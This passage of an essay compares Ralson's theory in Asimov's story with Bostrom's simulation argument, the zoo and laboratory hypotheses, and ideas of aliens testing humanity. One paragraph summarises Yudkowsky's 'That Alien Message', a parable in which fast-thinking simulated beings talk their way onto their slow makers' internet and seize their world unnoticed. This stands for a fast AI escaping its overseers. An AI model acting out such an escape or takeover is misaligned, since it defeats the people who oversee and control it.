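Ralson could make the theory testable by predicting a death rate. He might say, for example, that one person in ten is sensitive and will die within 100 days of starting work on a projector. About 100 of the first 1,000 mechanics who build projectors for the cities would then die, while at the ordinary suicide rate almost certainly none of them would kill themselves in that time. If all 1,000 lived, Ralson would have to cut his figure from 10% to about 0.3% or less, and cut it again if the next 1,000 lived too. He could keep doing this indefinitely, but he would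 soon be claiming only that the ring kills very few people.

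## Does the story support claims that we are simulated or being tested?

People who argue that we live in a simulation, or that aliens are testing us, do not seem to have used Asimov's story. Neither Sagan nor Greely, in his post for Stanford Law School, suggested that anyone is simulating or testing humanity. The best-known paper on the simulation argument opens with a remark about science fiction, but the remark refers to stories that predict enormous computing power, whereas Ralson's experimenters work with real planets. The story is therefore linked to these claims only by resemblance, which is much closer in some cases than in others.

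### Bostrom's argument

In that paper, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "posthuman" civilisation, which has most of the technology that physics and its supplies of material and energy allow. Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations, which recreate its ancestors' whole mental history. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied a brain's workings closely enough, perhaps synapse by synapse.

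Bostrom then estimates how much computation an ancestor simulation would need. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. That gives roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations for all of human history. (His stated range is ten times lower, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) By one estimate he cites, a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it would need about 15 millionths of a second even for the higher figure. A civilisation with a few such machines could run a vast number of ancestor simulations using only a small fraction of its computing power.

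The fraction of people with our kind of experience who live in simulations is then:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those interested in running ancestor simulations, and N_I is the average number that the interested ones run. The 1 stands for each civilisation's original history. The formula assumes that simulated histories contain about as many people as original ones. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for the argument in 2011.

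Suppose 1% of civilisations become posthuman and a tenth of those run an average of a million ancestor simulations each. Then 0.1% of all civilisations run them, the numerator is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.9%. At the same average, f_sim would fall to a half if only one civilisation in a million ran simulations, and to 1% if only about one in a hundred million did.

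Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions must be true:

1. Almost no human-level civilisations reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experience live in simulations.

The third proposition is about people in general, and Bostrom applies it to us using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing you know makes you more or less likely than the others to be one of them, your confidence that you are should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no visible effect. If 30% of people carry it and you have never had your DNA read, you should put your own chance of carrying it at 30%, however much you differ from the carriers in other ways.

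None of this is a claim that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three propositions. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and generally declines to name a figure. The second proposition is harder to believe than it looks, because practically every advanced civilisation would have to lose interest in simulating its ancestors, or ban such simulations and enforce the ban on its richest members.

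In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza disputed the estimate of the resources a simulation would need. He calculated the energy required to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at the lowest resolution compatible with neutrino detector data, and found all three out of reach for any civilisation whose universe has the same physics as ours. Bostrom replies that a simulation only has to look real from inside. It can leave out whatever nobody is examining, as computer games do, and if somebody notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's memory or run the scene again. He says critics like Vazza assume a simulation complete in every detail. Vazza's third case does not assume this, but Bostrom's reply probably still applies, since simulators could make up the detector readings without computing any neutrinos.

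The trouble with this reply is that no physical test could rule out makers who can fake any measurement, just as none could rule out Ralson's experimenters, who can set any law of nature. Bostrom answers that evidence can still change how likely each proposition is. If we learned that some hazard destroys nearly every advanced civilisation, the first proposition would become more likely and the third less likely. If we ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have strong evidence against the first two.

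### How Ralson's theory differs

Ralson thinks people are physical beings on a real planet, and he reasons from things that strike him as odd, such as Athens and our long lives. Bostrom's argument depends only on how many people live in simulations, so it would be just as good if every civilisation had risen and fallen at the same steady pace.

Bostrom writes in the FAQ that we should expect reports of "glitches" whether or not we live in a simulation, since people hallucinate, misremember and deceive themselves. These would be the most likely causes even inside a simulation, because anyone able to simulate conscious people could presumably stop them from noticing its faults. Blaustein diagnoses Ralson in much the same way. Bostrom's point also makes the penicillin ring seem clumsy. A simulator that wanted to stay hidden could delete Ralson's idea and leave him alive, so there would be no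 suicide figures for Darrity to collect.

Another of Bostrom's answers gives Ralson's suspicion more support. It concerns people so exceptional (his example is Elon Musk) that they wonder how they came to be in such a position. If simulators run many partial simulations centred on the most interesting people, those people have an extra reason to suspect that they are in one. Ralson, the only man who can design a defence against the bomb, would surely be one of them. But Bostrom calls this reasoning murky, and in his 2003 paper he estimates that simulations of a single life would have to outnumber complete ones by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

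Bostrom's formula would also leave out the culture dish in the story, even if the dish were a computer program, because the formula counts ancestor simulations. Ralson's experimenters are not our descendants and have no interest in their own past. Bostrom concentrated on ancestor simulations because his method is more solid there. It is less clear that the indifference principle works across very different kinds of observers. He also says that whoever built the computer we live in would be our home civilisation by definition, so calling them aliens adds little, though they might be very unlike us.

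The FAQ sketches a "terraformation argument" that is closer to Ralson's case because it concerns a physical world. Its conclusion is that either almost all civilisations at our stage never become able to make planets habitable and seed them with life, or almost all that can do so choose not to, or we almost certainly live on such a planet. Bostrom warns that the argument needs several doubtful assumptions. The inhabitants must be unable to tell what happened to their planet, each civilisation that seeds planets must seed a great many, creatures like us must evolve on them, and enough civilisations must have arisen early enough to seed them.

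Ralson could substitute breeding for terraforming, but the numbers required would be much harder to reach. If one civilisation in 1,000 breeds humanlike populations, each of those civilisations must breed 1,000 for half of all humanlike populations to be bred, and a million for 99.9% to be. Each bred population needs a planet and, at the pace of Ralson's own examples, thousands of years, whereas one very large computer can simulate a history in a few millionths of a second.

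The two theories are most alike in suggesting that technical progress might end the world. Bostrom suggests that simulators might stop a simulation when its inhabitants are about to become posthuman, simply because a civilisation that runs its own simulations would use too much computing power. Ralson expects a war when a strain has developed too far.

The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that finding experimental evidence that we are simulated could be dangerous, because our history would then stop resembling those of unsimulated civilisations. Simulators who wanted to learn about those civilisations might shut ours down. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run such experiments, but he considers philosophical argument safe because people in unsimulated civilisations would have the same arguments and draw the same conclusions.

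Ralson's research would fall on the dangerous side of that line, since he claims to have found marks of breeding in history that an unbred people would not have. But Greene's simulators would respond by ending everything at once. The ring in the story would do them little good, because it kills one physicist and leaves ten of his colleagues to decipher his notes.

Blaustein hopes that people can escape before their slow-living makers notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, imagined such an escape in his 2008 story "That Alien Message". In it, a human race somewhat smarter than ours sees the stars change brightness in a pattern, decodes it, and works out that it lives in a simulation whose makers think very slowly. Half a billion years pass in the simulation during three of the makers' days, so these makers are about 170,000 times slower than Ralson's, for whom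 a thousand years is a day. The simulated people talk their way onto the makers' version of the internet and take over their world before the makers suspect anything. Yudkowsky wrote the story as a parable about AI. Readers side with the humans, who stand for what he wants readers to fear, a machine that thinks much faster than the people who run it.

### The laboratory hypothesis

An idea from astronomy is much closer to Ralson's theory. The galaxy is old enough for other civilisations to have spread through it long ago, yet we see no sign of them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. As a solution, the radio astronomer John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and may have set us aside in a kind of wilderness area or zoo.

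In *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, Felton (2022) quotes Ball's reasoning. Ball expected backward civilisations to be destroyed, tamed or absorbed, leaving the most advanced ones in control. Since people already set land aside for wildlife, he thought advanced aliens might do the same for us. In a perfect zoo, he reasoned, the animals would not know they had keepers.

Ball also mentioned a "morbid and grotesque" variant, the laboratory hypothesis, in which aliens do not talk to us because they are experimenting on us. This is Ralson's theory without the genetics, the wars or the penicillin. Ball came closer still to the story in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985), which lists ten possible reasons why we are unaware of aliens, from there being no other civilisations to there being a supernatural god. The sixth and seventh are that aliens study us discreetly, the eighth is that they occasionally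 meddle, and the ninth is that we are an experiment in somebody's laboratory, which Ball labels the "Petri-dish Hypothesis". He may never have read Asimov's story. His short list of references contains no fiction, and a Petri dish is an obvious image for a scientist describing an experiment on living things.

Ball considered the zoo hypothesis scientific because it predicts that we will never find the keepers, so a single confirmed meeting would refute it. He considered the laboratory hypothesis unscientific because it makes no predictions and undermines its own premises. If aliens are interfering with us, we cannot trust our experiments or the evidence that made us suspect interference. He added that calling an idea unscientific is very different from calling it wrong.

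The complaint about predictions is only partly fair to Ralson, who did say that the people building the force field would die. The complaint about premises is more serious, because he learned about fruit flies, penicillin and Athens in a world that he thinks the experimenters arranged. Bostrom faces a similar difficulty, since our evidence about computers may be worthless if we live in a simulation. He points out that in that case the third proposition is true anyway. If we do not live in a simulation, the evidence is sound and leads to the three propositions. This answer does not work for Ralson, because if nobody is experimenting on us, his evidence is sound but shows only that Athens flourished and declined.

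A common objection to the zoo hypothesis is that it requires too much agreement. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) explains that if civilisations are common and evolved independently, they must all keep to the same policy of silence, because any one that broke it could reveal the others. An experiment on humanity would have the same problem with neighbouring civilisations unless a single owner controlled the whole region. Ralson supposes something like this when he says that every star is an incubator, which avoids the objection only by assuming that the experimenters control them all.

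### Breeding, observing and testing

Breeders choose which animals reproduce in order to change the next generation, while observers leave the animals alone and take notes. Testing someone means setting a standard and making something depend on whether that person meets it.

In Ball's zoo hypothesis, aliens only observe humanity, but observers need not be friendly. Centauri Dreams' *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015) quotes the opening of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), which likens humanity to tiny creatures under a microscope while the Martians plan their invasion. Ralson's experimenters breed people and observe the results. His idea and the zoo hypothesis both depend on a guess about what aliens want.

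An experiment can test a theory without testing its subjects, so the story's experimenters are not necessarily testing us. When biologists cross red-eyed fruit flies with white-eyed ones, no fly passes or fails. Similarly, a human strain that turned out dull might teach the experimenters as much as a brilliant one.

A bacteriologist lays a penicillin ring to stop anything crossing it, so the experimenters would regard a survivor as a leak, even though the ring looks more like a test because some people get through it and others do not. Ralson's history also shows no sign that humanity is being judged against a standard. He counts both the social reformers of ancient Israel and the artists of Athens among his cultural spurts, and he says that war came to both. An examiner marking humanity on goodness or talent would probably not have failed them.

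Other people have suggested real tests. Felton describes a version of the zoo hypothesis in which aliens will make contact once we have passed some technological or political threshold, such as no longer trying to destroy each other. Bostrom raises the possibility that simulators reward or punish us on moral grounds, perhaps in an afterlife. The simulators could not rule out being simulated themselves, so they would have the same reason to behave well.

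To find evidence for a test of this kind, we would have to identify the standard and show that some kind of conduct brings better fortune than ordinary causes can explain. This is difficult because honest and peaceful people often prosper for ordinary reasons. A threshold that nobody has yet passed would leave no such evidence.

Ralson's theory offers no reward for good conduct. Blaustein urges people not to use the bomb on each other, and aliens waiting for humanity to pass a threshold before making contact might want to see the same restraint. If we showed it, those aliens would introduce themselves, but Ralson's experimenters would have to deal with us as contamination in their laboratory.
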